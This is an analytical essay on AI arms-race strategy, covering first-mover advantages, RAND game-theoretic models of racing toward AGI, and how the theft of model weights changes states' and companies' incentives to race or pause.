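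A treaty can slow a race in the number of weapons but leave a race in their quality free to speed up. In 1972 the superpowers agreed to limit the number of their missiles. Both then began what *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes as a far more expensive race in quality. The United States spent heavily on accuracy, stealth and speed, which arguably made a first strike more tempting. Anyone who looked only at the number of missiles would have thought the rivalry was easing.

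### Peace at one level, conflict at another

Stable nuclear forces may also shift conflict to lower levels of violence, an effect the political scientist Glenn Snyder named the stability-instability paradox in the 1960s. If neither side can gain by starting a nuclear war, neither can credibly threaten to start one over anything less than an all-out attack. This worried American planners because the United States had promised to defend Western Europe, where many of them expected the Soviet army to win a conventional war. The strategist Colin Gray concluded that the United States could not safely accept so much crisis stability. Schelling and his co-author Morton Halperin agreed that making total war less likely might make local wars more likely, but thought this could be an acceptable tradeoff.

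In his later essay on arms control, Jervis replies that the paradox assumes a barrier between small wars and large ones that doesn't exist. During the Cuban crisis, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes, which convinced President Kennedy that he couldn't let the situation continue. Leaders who know this can happen have reason to avoid even a small war with a nuclear power, however secure both sides' missiles are.

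The paradox has some statistical support. Trager describes the first systematic test of it, which used data on past disputes between states, and reports that the result holds after controlling for other factors and doesn't seem to come from how states end up with stable nuclear forces. Jervis's point probably weakens the effect without removing it.

The paradox can affect arms races as well as wars. A government that doubts its nuclear weapons will deter a conventional attack has more reason to match its rival's tanks and aircraft. A conventional build-up could therefore speed up even as nuclear crises become calmer.

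### Whether rivals really drive build-ups

All of this assumes that states arm in response to each other. The peace researcher Dieter Senghaas called the action-reaction account highly dubious, if not completely false. In his view, histories of individual weapons show that each country's arms policy follows its own internal demands. Other scholars explain build-ups by interest groups, a country's leadership of an alliance, or technology that seems to make the next step necessary. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* adds that the most thorough study of the Soviet-American competition, an official history that drew on classified documents, largely ruled out arms racing as the explanation for each side's forces.

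Smith finds limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type in data on military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to fit better from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Tests of the model are hard to interpret whether they fail or succeed. A test could fail because the researcher chose the wrong measure of arms, time lag or exchange rate. It could also succeed when the two states aren't reacting to each other, because spending that grows ever faster on both sides, as it did before 1914, could come from two arms industries that each lobby their own government, or from two states that both fear a third.

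The critics' best example is the Soviet build-up of the 1970s, which continued even though the Soviet Union already had a force that could survive an attack. Acton answers that nobody should have expected it to stop, since fear of a first strike is only one reason to build. He thinks it is fairer to ask whether states that fear for their forces start building, and Khrushchev's decisions in 1962 suggest that they do. This is a reasonable defence of the idea that fear matters, but he also has to accept that removing the fear may not end a race.

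Richardson's equations show how much the effect of one state's disarmament depends on why both states armed. With a and b at 1, two states that react strongly to each other (k = l = 0.5, g = h = 10) settle at 20 units of arms each, and so do two states that mostly follow pressures at home (k = l = 0.1, g = h = 18). If one state gives up all its arms and keeps them at zero, the other falls to 10 units in the first pair but only to 18 in the second.

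## Three first-mover advantages: striking first, building first and adopting first

In writing about AI, "first-mover advantage" can mean three things. The first-strike advantage, which appeared earlier as the difference between S and F, is how much better off a state is if it strikes first than if its enemy does. The first-to-build advantage is how much better off it is if it develops AGI first rather than second. The first-to-adopt advantage is how much better off it is if it puts AGI to use across its economy and armed forces before its rival does rather than after.

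*First Mover Typology for the Space Domain*, by McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, criticizes American commanders for often talking about moving first without saying what the move is. It could be investing in a new capability, revealing it, moving forces into position or using them. The paper also recommends that planners compare the results of moving first with those of waiting, rather than compare their country with its rival. A country can be far ahead of its rival and still gain little by going first. For example, the United States would probably remain much richer than North Korea whether it adopted AGI a year before or a year after North Korea did.

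### Cases where only one of them is large

In the 1970s the United States deployed missiles that each carried several separately aimed warheads, and the Soviet Union did the same a few years later. By the 1980s the American head start was worth little, and the missiles had no use in the wider economy. But they made silos vulnerable, so striking first offered a large advantage in land-based missiles.

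Building first was the advantage that mattered most with the atomic bomb in 1945. The United States would have been far worse off building it second, especially if Germany had built it first. Japan had no bomb, so the United States did not have to fear a nuclear first strike. Wide adoption also mattered little because, as Ding and Dafoe (2021) point out in *Engines of Power*, nuclear fission had few military uses apart from the bomb.

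The countries that adopted electricity most widely gained the most from it. Russia pioneered jamming enemy radio in combat, against Japan in 1904, but it had a weak electrical industry and gained much less from electricity than Britain did. By 1914 about half the British battle fleet could aim and fire its guns together from a central position, and during the war British radio intelligence tracked German ships and broke their codes. Electricity gave surprise attackers little advantage, and searchlights, one of its earliest military uses, mainly helped defenders.

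### The case that building first is decisive

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AGI could give its first owner a lead that lasts for years or indefinitely. They start with AI research. If a company ran 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, the copies could nominally do as much work as a million human researchers. They assume only a tenfold speedup overall, which would still fit a decade of progress into a year. Anthropic's speedup was still less than twofold in August 2026, but the company thinks a dramatic speedup is possible as soon as early 2027.

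A short head start could then become a large lead. Suppose the leader begins this process six months before the follower, and each side makes ten years of ordinary progress per year after it starts. When the follower starts, the leader is five years of progress ahead. The gap stays at five years while both continue at that pace, although the follower reaches each milestone only six months late. The gap grows if the pace keeps rising as the systems improve, but if progress levels off, the follower catches up six months after the leader stalls. How much the lead matters therefore depends largely on whether the leader can do something irreversible in those six months.

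Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of military advantage that could follow. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals even though their nuclear deterrents remained intact, for instance by using a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also escape nuclear retaliation, perhaps by locating every submarine and mobile launcher or by building a reliable missile defence. Its rivals would then be at its mercy. Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would also speed up all later military research, so a rival that countered one weapon might soon face another.

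RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, puts the sudden emergence of "decisive wonder weapons" at the top of its list. It advises the government to look for possible routes to such a weapon and to let military operators experiment with AI.

All of this holds even if a strategic monopoly is unlikely. A government that saw even a one-in-ten chance of ending up at its rival's mercy could reasonably give up a great deal to avoid it.

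### What AGI could win from a nuclear state

The political scientist James Fearon thinks these fears are exaggerated. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that a state with AGI couldn't safely invade a state with well-protected nuclear weapons, or force such a state to give up anything it cared about deeply.

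Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat the enemy's army to destroy the enemy's cities. A nuclear missile can reach the cities without the army being defeated first. This is why North Korea, with about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy by comparison, is quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but hasn't been able to make the Kim regime stop its nuclear programme. If AGI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea's missiles would deter an invasion just as well.

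Fearon compares intense conflicts between major powers before 1945 to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about what is at stake can outbid a stronger opponent. AGI would greatly help a state in the first kind of conflict but would help much less in the second.

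To escape the auction, the leader would have to destroy the follower's nuclear weapons in one strike or intercept almost all of them. Fearon thinks a disarming strike is too complicated for anyone to trust without a realistic test, which nobody could run. He thinks a near-perfect missile defence would be even harder, and a country facing one could try to smuggle nuclear bombs across the border, as traffickers do with drugs.

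He also objects to assuming that AGI has whatever ability would support an argument. If AGI could do anything that physics allows, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. Some limits would apply to any intelligence. If a general privately tosses a coin to choose between two lines of attack, the enemy's AGI can't predict the result because it can't get the information it would need.

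Fearon argues convincingly that building AGI first would not quickly bring a strategic monopoly, but his argument does less to rule out subnuclear dominance. Nuclear deterrence doesn't protect a country that has neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally, and a nuclear state can't credibly threaten nuclear war over every interest it has. Fearon accepts that the first state to exploit AGI on the battlefield might seize marginal territory, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He also mentions that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Taiwan makes many of the world's most advanced AI chips, so capturing it could be a very large gain even if no nuclear power lost its own territory.

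Fearon makes one more exception, for an AGI that could control the minds of leaders or whole populations. He considers this fanciful but admits he has no answer to it.

### Whether a lead would come suddenly and last

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that there will be a moment when one side has superintelligence and the other doesn't. He expects it to emerge through many small steps and to reach different fields at different times, so neither country gets an advantage everywhere at once. In fields such as biology and strategic decision-making, chance and complicated interactions limit what even a superintelligent AI could achieve. Breakthroughs also take time to use, because scientists have to validate a discovery and factories have to make the product. If he is right, a rival would have many chances to notice it was falling behind and respond before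 it was helpless.

But small steps can still come quickly. In the example of the six-month head start, the leader progresses smoothly yet ends up five years ahead. Uneven progress could also be dangerous if the leader were ahead in hacking or targeting, where a military could use an advantage sooner than in, say, drug development. If Mazarr is right, a sudden monopoly is less likely, but the lead could still be large.

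*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that leads in AI tend to be short because knowledge leaks. Its best example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It was the company's first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. The paper concludes that a leader who speeds up may speed up its rivals too.

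They doubt that self-improving AI would change this, because returns on research usually diminish, and chips and electricity would limit how fast even an automated laboratory could work. They also see few network effects in AI, meaning a model doesn't become much more valuable to each user as more people use it. Customers can therefore switch easily, which makes it hard to turn an early lead into lasting control of the market.

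The o1 case is weaker evidence about a secret military project, because a leader that never released its best model would reveal less to its rivals. And if research ever sped up tenfold, a four-month delay would amount to more than three years of ordinary progress. Arbel and Tokson themselves mention two technologies where leads have lasted decades, stealth aircraft and the lithography machines used to make advanced chips. Both depend on expensive factories and practical knowledge that is hard to copy. A lead in AI models may therefore be short while a lead in the chips that run them lasts much longer.

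### Slow adoption and the fast follower

Even if only one state had AGI, it would still have to put it to use. Ding and Dafoe call electricity and AI general-purpose technologies, by which they mean technologies that keep improving, have a wide range of uses and need other technologies to change around them. Factory owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners reorganised their factories so that each machine had its own motor. The first industrial dynamos appeared in the 1870s, but electricity didn't have its full effect on manufacturing productivity until the 1920s.

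Armed forces were slow as well. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Even Bradley Fiske, a naval officer who had spent years promoting electricity, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Submarines, which have a much narrower range of uses, spread faster. The US Navy introduced the first modern one in 1900, and by 1913 all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets.

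If AGI follows the path of electricity, a six-month lead in building it would matter little compared with the years an army needs to reorganise around it. AGI might spread faster than electricity did, since it is software that can run in existing data centres and could plan much of its own introduction. But the navy's trouble with radio was mostly about authority, and better planning wouldn't necessarily have persuaded its captains. Fearon makes a similar point about weapons. Even if AGI worked out how to make drone swarms extremely effective, people would still have to build factories, train units and resolve disagreements over thousands of small decisions.

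Adopting first can matter even when adoption is slow. The political scientist Michael Horowitz has suggested that AI developed by private companies could spread quickly to armed forces around the world and narrow the gaps between them. Ding and Dafoe reply that owning a dynamo doesn't mean a military has adopted electricity. They think general-purpose technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology, and that the advantage can be very large. Britain had 154 military aeroplanes at the start of the First World War. By the end, British factories, which relied on cheap electricity, were making 30,000 a year. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) likewise describes the competition with China as an "AI diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to build AGI.

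The second state to build AGI could therefore be the first to benefit from it. Suppose the leader takes eight years to spread AGI through its economy and armed forces, while the follower gets AGI two years later but needs only five years to spread it. The follower finishes in year seven, a year before the leader. In general, a follower finishes first if its delay in getting the technology is shorter than the time it saves in adopting it.

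Countries and companies have sometimes gained an advantage by adopting ideas that a rival developed. In the 1970s and 1980s, the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov developed the idea of a smaller force built around advanced technology, but according to McClintock and colleagues, the United States invested heavily in a version of it and fielded it first. Google invented the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google.

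Karl Mueller of RAND, in another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks China might choose to be a fast follower. Its leaders might be content to let the Americans build AGI first if they expected China to make better use of it, and they might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company. Espionage would then be a priority. The main reason to doubt that China could adopt AGI faster is its shortage of AI chips, which are a large part of the industrial base that AI needs.

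### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

In a crisis, leaders will act on their beliefs about these advantages, and those beliefs may be wrong. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that whoever reaches AGI first will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage. RAND's Day After AGI exercises provide some evidence of how such expectations might affect American decisions.

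*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which ten to sixteen people spend two hours playing the senior members of the US National Security Council, with a facilitator as the National Security Advisor. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and changes halfway through, usually for the worse. RAND invites current and former officials, its own analysts and outside experts. In four runs of a scenario about rogue AI agents, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. Girven, also of RAND, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios in about a year.

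*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of "Two Moonshots", the scenario most relevant to first-mover advantages. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second half, a leading American company said it had passed a performance threshold it considered to be AGI, and asked for direct government support.

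Participants disagreed about what the United States would lose if China developed AGI first. This affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI development but could undermine crisis stability with China. Those who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing normal government procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put more weight on safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Participants also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

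The exercises show that experienced people can accept risks to crisis stability because of what they believe about building AGI first, but they are weaker evidence that the belief makes people willing to accept those risks. RAND didn't assign beliefs to participants at random, and someone who already favours a hard line on China may be quicker to believe that losing the race would be a disaster. Participants played only the American side, so we can learn little from the results about how Chinese leaders would react.

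### Which advantage a stolen model reduces

The theft of a model directly reduces the first-to-build advantage. If the follower copies the leader's AGI three months after it is finished, the leader gets only three months of exclusive use, plus any advantage it still has in chips, staff and unfinished successor models. The size of the loss depends on what the leader could have done with a longer monopoly. If Hendrycks and his co-authors are right, the loss is enormous unless the leader has already used its three months to do something irreversible. The loss is smaller if Fearon and Mazarr are right.

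Stealing a frontier AI model changes the advantage of striking first only if someone uses the model to threaten or protect nuclear forces, for example by making submarines easier to find or silos harder to destroy. Anyone who claims that theft makes a first strike less tempting therefore has to explain how the model would be used and which side would benefit.

The first-to-adopt advantage depends on chips, factories and officers willing to change how they work, and a thief gets none of these with the weights. Theft may change which side adopts first without changing how much adopting first is worth. In the earlier example, the follower got AGI two years late and finished adopting it one year before the leader. If theft cut that delay to three months, the follower would finish almost three years before the leader, and the leader would have more reason to speed up its adoption.

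## Before a theft: how the prospect of losing a model changes the decision to race

States decide how fast to build AGI before they know whether a rival will steal it, so the prospect of theft can slow the race only by changing what they expect to gain from winning.

A simple RAND model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) can be used to test how the prospect of theft changes the decision to race. Two countries each choose once, simultaneously, whether to develop AGI carefully or to race, which means putting less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance of being first is x, which is below one half. If at least one races, both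 lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control over AGI and war between great powers.

Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. Racing against a racing rival raises it from x to 0.5. The gain is the same in both cases, so racing is the better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Take A = 100, B = 20, x = 0.3 and c = 10. The better chance of being first is worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, more than the cost of 10. The table gives one country's expected payoff.

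| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 60 | 34 |
| Country races | 66 | 50 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, each country gets more by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 50 each, although they would get 60 each if both were careful.

If c were 20, racing against a careful rival would yield only 56, and two careful countries would have no reason to switch to racing. But a country whose rival raced would still do better by racing too, because it would lose the 20 whether or not it raced. Mutual care and mutual racing would then both be equilibria, meaning that neither country could gain by changing its choice alone.

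### Adding theft to the model

The RAND model has no term for theft, so this section adds one, q. Results that depend on q are not findings of Abraham and colleagues.

Suppose the loser soon copies the winner's model with probability q, and the two countries are then equally well off. The expected gap between winning and losing shrinks from A − B to (1 − q)(A − B). As long as either country could be the thief, the value of a copied model doesn't affect this gap, because a country gets the same amount after a theft whether it won or lost. B already includes what the second country gains as AGI spreads by ordinary means, so q should count only thefts that give that country more than it would have gained anyway.

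With the same numbers as before, the gain from racing is 16 × (1 − q). It falls below the cost of 10 once q is above 0.375.

| Chance of theft (q) | Gain from racing | Is racing always better? | How likely the rival must be to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | Yes | Holding back never pays |
| 0.25 | 12 | Yes | Holding back never pays |
| 0.5 | 8 | No | Over 80% |
| 0.75 | 4 | No | Over 40% |
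| 0.9 | 1.6 | No | Over 16% |

The last column shows why theft makes restraint possible but not certain. Racing always brings the gain in the second column, but it adds the cost of 10 only if the rival is careful, because a racing rival has already imposed that cost. At q = 0.5, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too, and few governments have that much confidence in an adversary. If theft is nearly certain, a country should hold back even if it has only a little confidence that its rival will.

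Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar pattern in a more elaborate model of two companies that can change speed at any time. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is an equilibrium but lasting restraint is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria. The racing equilibrium disappears only when the risk is high.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against Racing to AGI*, think that cyberattacks, or the threat of them, make it harder to gain a big lead and so modestly lower the expected benefits of racing when opponents don't race. In the example, a cut of a fifth would leave a gain of 12.8, and both countries would still race. They add that AI might help developers prevent such attacks reliably, in which case q would fall just as the models became most valuable.

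Countries can also restrain each other from racing without any theft. In another version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in every round until someone builds AGI, and each can threaten to race in every later round if the other races. Suppose each round has a one-in-five chance of producing AGI, and ignore any earnings along the way. A country that breaks an agreement not to race then has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 66 + 0.8 × 50 = 53.2, compared with 60 for keeping it. Theft at q = 0.5 lowers the payoff from breaking the agreement only slightly, to 51.6.

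The threat works only if each country can tell that the other has started racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A spy inside a laboratory would shorten that delay, so the spy's reports might do more to sustain restraint than the stolen AI model does.

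### When only one side can steal

One country may do most of the stealing, because the leader has more worth stealing and one side may have better spies or better security. Suppose that only one country can steal, that it succeeds half the time when it loses the race, and that a copied model is worth 60 to each country.

The potential victim expects 80 if it wins, halfway between 100 and 60, and 20 if it loses. The potential thief gets 100 if it wins and expects 40 if it loses. For each, winning is worth 60 more than losing, so racing is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, and both race. If either could steal from the other, the difference would be 40 and racing would be worth only 8. Racing stops being the better choice only when one-way theft is more than 75% likely, twice the threshold for two-way theft.

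The value of a copied model now matters too. If a copy is worth 90 to each country, because most of AGI's benefits survive sharing, racing is worth 15 to the victim and 9 to the thief. The thief would be willing to hold back if the victim did, but the victim races, so the thief does too. If a copy is worth 30, the figures are reversed and the outcome is the same. To prevent a race, theft therefore has to weaken both countries' incentive to race, and a country that is confident in its own security may keep racing however easily it can steal from its rival.

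One-way copying gives the leader some room to slow down. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind gets 81% of its early progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stops, this source of progress runs out as the gap closes, and the follower takes twelve months to catch up instead of six. A leader that stops training new models also leaves nothing new to steal. But the room to slow down is limited, and both countries racing remains an equilibrium even when they could sustain an agreement to pause.

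At the opposite extreme, everyone gets every advance immediately. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this as open publication among competing companies, but the reasoning also applies when all the companies steal from one another. If every company publishes its findings immediately, none can get ahead. Each company's research also speeds up all the others, so it has to consider the full danger its work creates. Gan shows that companies that care only about their own payoffs would then slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

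In Gan's main example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe during that time is 75%. A shared rule lengthens this to 69 months and cuts the risk to 6%. If a head start matters half as much for winning, the companies take about 29 months and the risk is 49%. Several of the inputs, including the 75%, are judgments taken from a scenario, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

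Real theft erodes a company's lead much less than immediate publication would. With Gan's numbers, a company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the market. If theft cut its lead to three months, it would still have a 39% chance, compared with a third if all three were level. Stolen weights also don't include research that the owner hasn't yet built into a model, so the owner still has a reason to work faster in private.

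### Unequal copies and extra danger

The assumption that theft leaves both countries equal probably overstates what a thief with fewer chips would gain. If a copy closes only 30% of the gap between winner and loser, the gain from racing is 0.7 × 16 = 11.2 even when theft is certain, which is still more than the cost of 10. Expecting theft may therefore not change either country's decision, because the winner keeps enough of its advantage.

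Theft could also make AGI more dangerous by putting it in more hands. The effect on the race depends on which models become more dangerous when stolen. Suppose first that a stolen model does extra harm only if it came out of a race, for instance because its developer skipped safety work, and that this harm reduces each country's payoff by 10. Racing now risks this loss as well as the original one, so it stops being the better choice once q exceeds 0.23, rather than 0.375.

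Now suppose any stolen model does the same extra harm, because a thief can also remove the safeguards from a carefully built one. Each country then expects to lose 10q whatever either country chooses, so the extra harm lowers both countries' payoffs without affecting their decision to race. At q = 0.5 and with a copy worth 60, two careful countries get 55 each and two racing countries get 45 each. Without theft, they would have raced and got 50 each. The risk of theft therefore leaves them better off only if it leads them to hold back more than half the time.

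Abraham and colleagues list related weaknesses in their model. The danger might be greater if both countries race than if only one does, and it might rise or fall with the size of the prize. They also note that a lagging country could gain by learning from the leader's efforts. If this made second place better than first (B above A), nobody would race to be first. Theft could make second place more attractive because a thief avoids much of the cost of development, but a country that waits to steal a model needs someone else to build it.

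### Why investment continues despite weak security

In *Hot Take*, Jordan couldn't explain why investors pay for AGI that a government could steal, or why people pay to build models whose weights they then publish. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, announced over $53 billion of investment on a roadmap to superintelligence. Alibaba has published the weights of many of its Qwen models, so keeping weights secret can't be essential to its business.

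What the owner keeps after a theft explains part of this, but the income it earns before AGI explains more. RAND's multi-round model includes that income. With a one-in-five chance of AGI in each round, countries can expect four rounds of income first. At q = 0.5, a country that races alone ends up 2 points worse off when AGI arrives than if it had held back. Racing makes up for that loss if it earns the country more than 0.5 extra points in each earlier round, assuming that each country chooses once and keeps to its choice, so nobody can punish it for racing. Better products could easily bring in that much, even if everyone expects the AGI itself to be stolen.

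Companies may also want better models even when none of them can get ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, but its own capability matters more, so both gain when they advance together. Suppose two equally capable companies increase their profits by 20% a year if both race, and by 10% if they advance only as fast as safety research allows. Both do better by racing if the risk of a disaster that would end their profits is below 10% a year. They would still have this reason to race if theft kept them exactly level and neither could take the lead.

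When a foreign government steals a model, the theft may hurt the developer's country much more than the developer's investors. A Chinese agency that copied an OpenAI model could use it for hacking or weapons research without taking any American customers. This difference doesn't appear in the RAND model, where countries guide their companies' choices. In practice, a government might see less point in an expensive race for a secret it can't keep, while its companies keep racing because their customers are still paying.

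The investment figures show that weak security hasn't removed the incentive to build, so Jordan's prediction that almost nobody would invest is wrong. His weaker claim, that better security makes racing somewhat more attractive, could still be right, because nobody knows how much more investors would have spent if they had expected companies to keep their models safe from theft.

### When the catastrophe cancels out

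Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that even an enormous shared danger won't deter countries that are already racing. The first country to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. If it isn't safe, each country loses D. Their expected payoffs are

leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

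follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares going first with going second. Going first is better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader expects a net gain only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π), which rises with D. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region".

If I = 10, π = 0.8, D = 200 and S = 0, the suicide region runs from V = 12.5 to V = 62.5. At V = 40, the leader expects to lose 18 and the follower 40, so each would rather go first, although both would lose nothing if neither deployed AGI.

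The same cancellation appears in the RAND table, where a country with a racing rival incurs the loss of 10 whether or not it races. In RAND's model both countries can hold back, and if they do, neither incurs this loss. Tan instead assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy AGI if the country waits. If the country trusted its rival to wait, it would compare a loss of 18 with no loss, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision. Tan's result is therefore strongest late in a race between countries that have given up on an agreement.

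Theft would act through S, the follower's share. Tan proposes to raise S with a "windfall clause", a treaty that shares out the gains from AGI. The suicide region disappears once S reaches

(1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is 0.44 in the example. If a successful theft gives the follower half the value and a failed one gives it nothing, its expected share is q/2. Theft would then have to be 89% likely to close the region. With D at 2,000, it would have to be about 99% likely. The greater the danger, the more certain theft has to be, so a moderate chance of theft does much less here than in the RAND example. A treaty would also be a firmer basis for restraint, since both countries would know the share in advance, whereas the leader can always spend more on security to reduce the thief's chances.

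Tan adds that a country may race out of good intentions. If it thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, it wants to go first to protect everyone, itself included. Suppose it gives its own AGI a 0.8 chance of being safe and its rival's a 0.7 chance. Going first then reduces its expected loss by 200 × 0.1 = 20. That is twice the cost of deployment, so it would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it.

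A country may race to build AGI first so that a careful developer controls it. The prospect of theft weakens this motive if the thief would remove the safeguards, because going first would no longer ensure careful control. But the country might think a rival running a copy of a safe model is less dangerous than a rival building its own. It would then still want to be first, and might not even mind the theft.

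### When a pause is in both countries' interest

Roussel and colleagues ask when two states would each choose to pause work on superintelligence out of self-interest. In their model, a state that races runs a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so W measures the winner's advantage. In a catastrophe everyone loses C, which can be larger than anything a state could win. The model also includes the leader's head start and how uncertain the outcome of the race is.

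Theft would reduce W, which makes a pause easier. For two evenly matched states in a race with little uncertainty, the model's formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable when C is above 1.59 if the winner takes everything (W = 1), or above 0.81 if theft lowers W to 0.7.

Stolen models might also narrow the leader's head start, which can instead encourage the leader to race, because a state can pause and still expect to win only if it is far ahead. The table applies the formulas to a catastrophe that is as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1). The large head start gives the leader a 95% chance of winning if both states make the same choice.

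| Head start | Winner's advantage | What the states do |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| Large | 0.7 | Leader pauses, follower races |
| None | 1 | Both race |
| None | 0.7 | Both pause or both race |

If theft removes the leader's head start but doesn't change what the winner gains (W), both states race where only one did before. If theft also reduces W, both might pause, but they might equally both race. A theft of today's models would mainly affect the head start, while the expectation that the final model will be stolen would affect W. A leader could therefore lose its current advantage to spies and still believe that it is worth reaching superintelligence first.

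The model of the race assumes that the race ends as soon as one state succeeds, so the risk of catastrophe depends only on how careful the winner is. If the winner's AI is stolen, the risk also depends on the thief, who would run the same AI and might be less careful. Pausing to make its system safe would then protect the leader less.

### Sabotage as an alternative to theft

States can also interfere with each other's projects. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as playing a prisoner's dilemma. They would grow fastest by cooperating, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes to the model makes the competition worse. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeated play can support restraint.

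Root finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment (AI pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend) and proliferation. A wonder weapon would be less decisive if the rival could soon steal and copy it, but the theft would also be a form of proliferation. The cooperation Root has in mind would support nonproliferation, so fear of theft might lead the two governments to work together to prevent it.

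Theft could also replace some sabotage. A state that expects to copy its rival's finished model has a reason to let the rival finish it. If better security prevents copying, sabotage may look like the only way to avoid falling behind.

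## After a theft: how a narrower lead changes the pace of the race

Expecting theft can slow a race because it makes winning worth less. Once a theft has happened, the follower is closer to the leader and has a better model to help with its AI research. The leader then has less time for safety work or negotiation. Unless both sides expect more thefts, winning is worth as much as before, so the race may speed up.

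### The months a leader loses

The most detailed example comes from a comment in an online forum. In it, a leader has a model that can automate 90% of AI research tasks. At full speed, the leader could train a much better model in four months, and something close to superintelligence in another four. The follower gets a copy of the first model but has only a fifth of the leader's computing power, so it needs 20 months for each step.

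The leader would win by 32 months on these figures, and the race is tense only because neither side knows them. The leader thinks each of the follower's steps could take from 5 to 80 months, and it worries about the low end. According to the comment, the leader can therefore count on only 5 months before the follower has superintelligence. If the leader had kept its model secure, the follower would have needed at least 12 more months to build an equally good one, so the leader could have counted on 17 months.

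The comment contains a small error here, because 5 months is the low estimate for one step and the follower has to take two. The leader's margin should be 10 months with the theft and 22 months without it. The argument still holds with these figures. If the leader spends half its computing power on safety, its own two steps take 16 months instead of 8, which is within the 22-month margin but longer than the 10-month one.

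The comment adds that both sides would think the follower could easily win, but its own ranges imply a smaller chance, at least while the leader goes at full speed.

| What the leader does | Follower's chance of winning after a theft | Follower's chance without a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Works at full speed | 9% | Under 1% |
| Spends half its computing power on safety | 22% | 5% |

These are the leader's own estimates, assuming that its ranges are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, that its errors about the two sides are independent, and that a side that is quick at one step is equally quick at the next. Devoting half the computing power to safety raises the leader's chance of losing by 13 percentage points after a theft, compared with 4 or 5 points without one.

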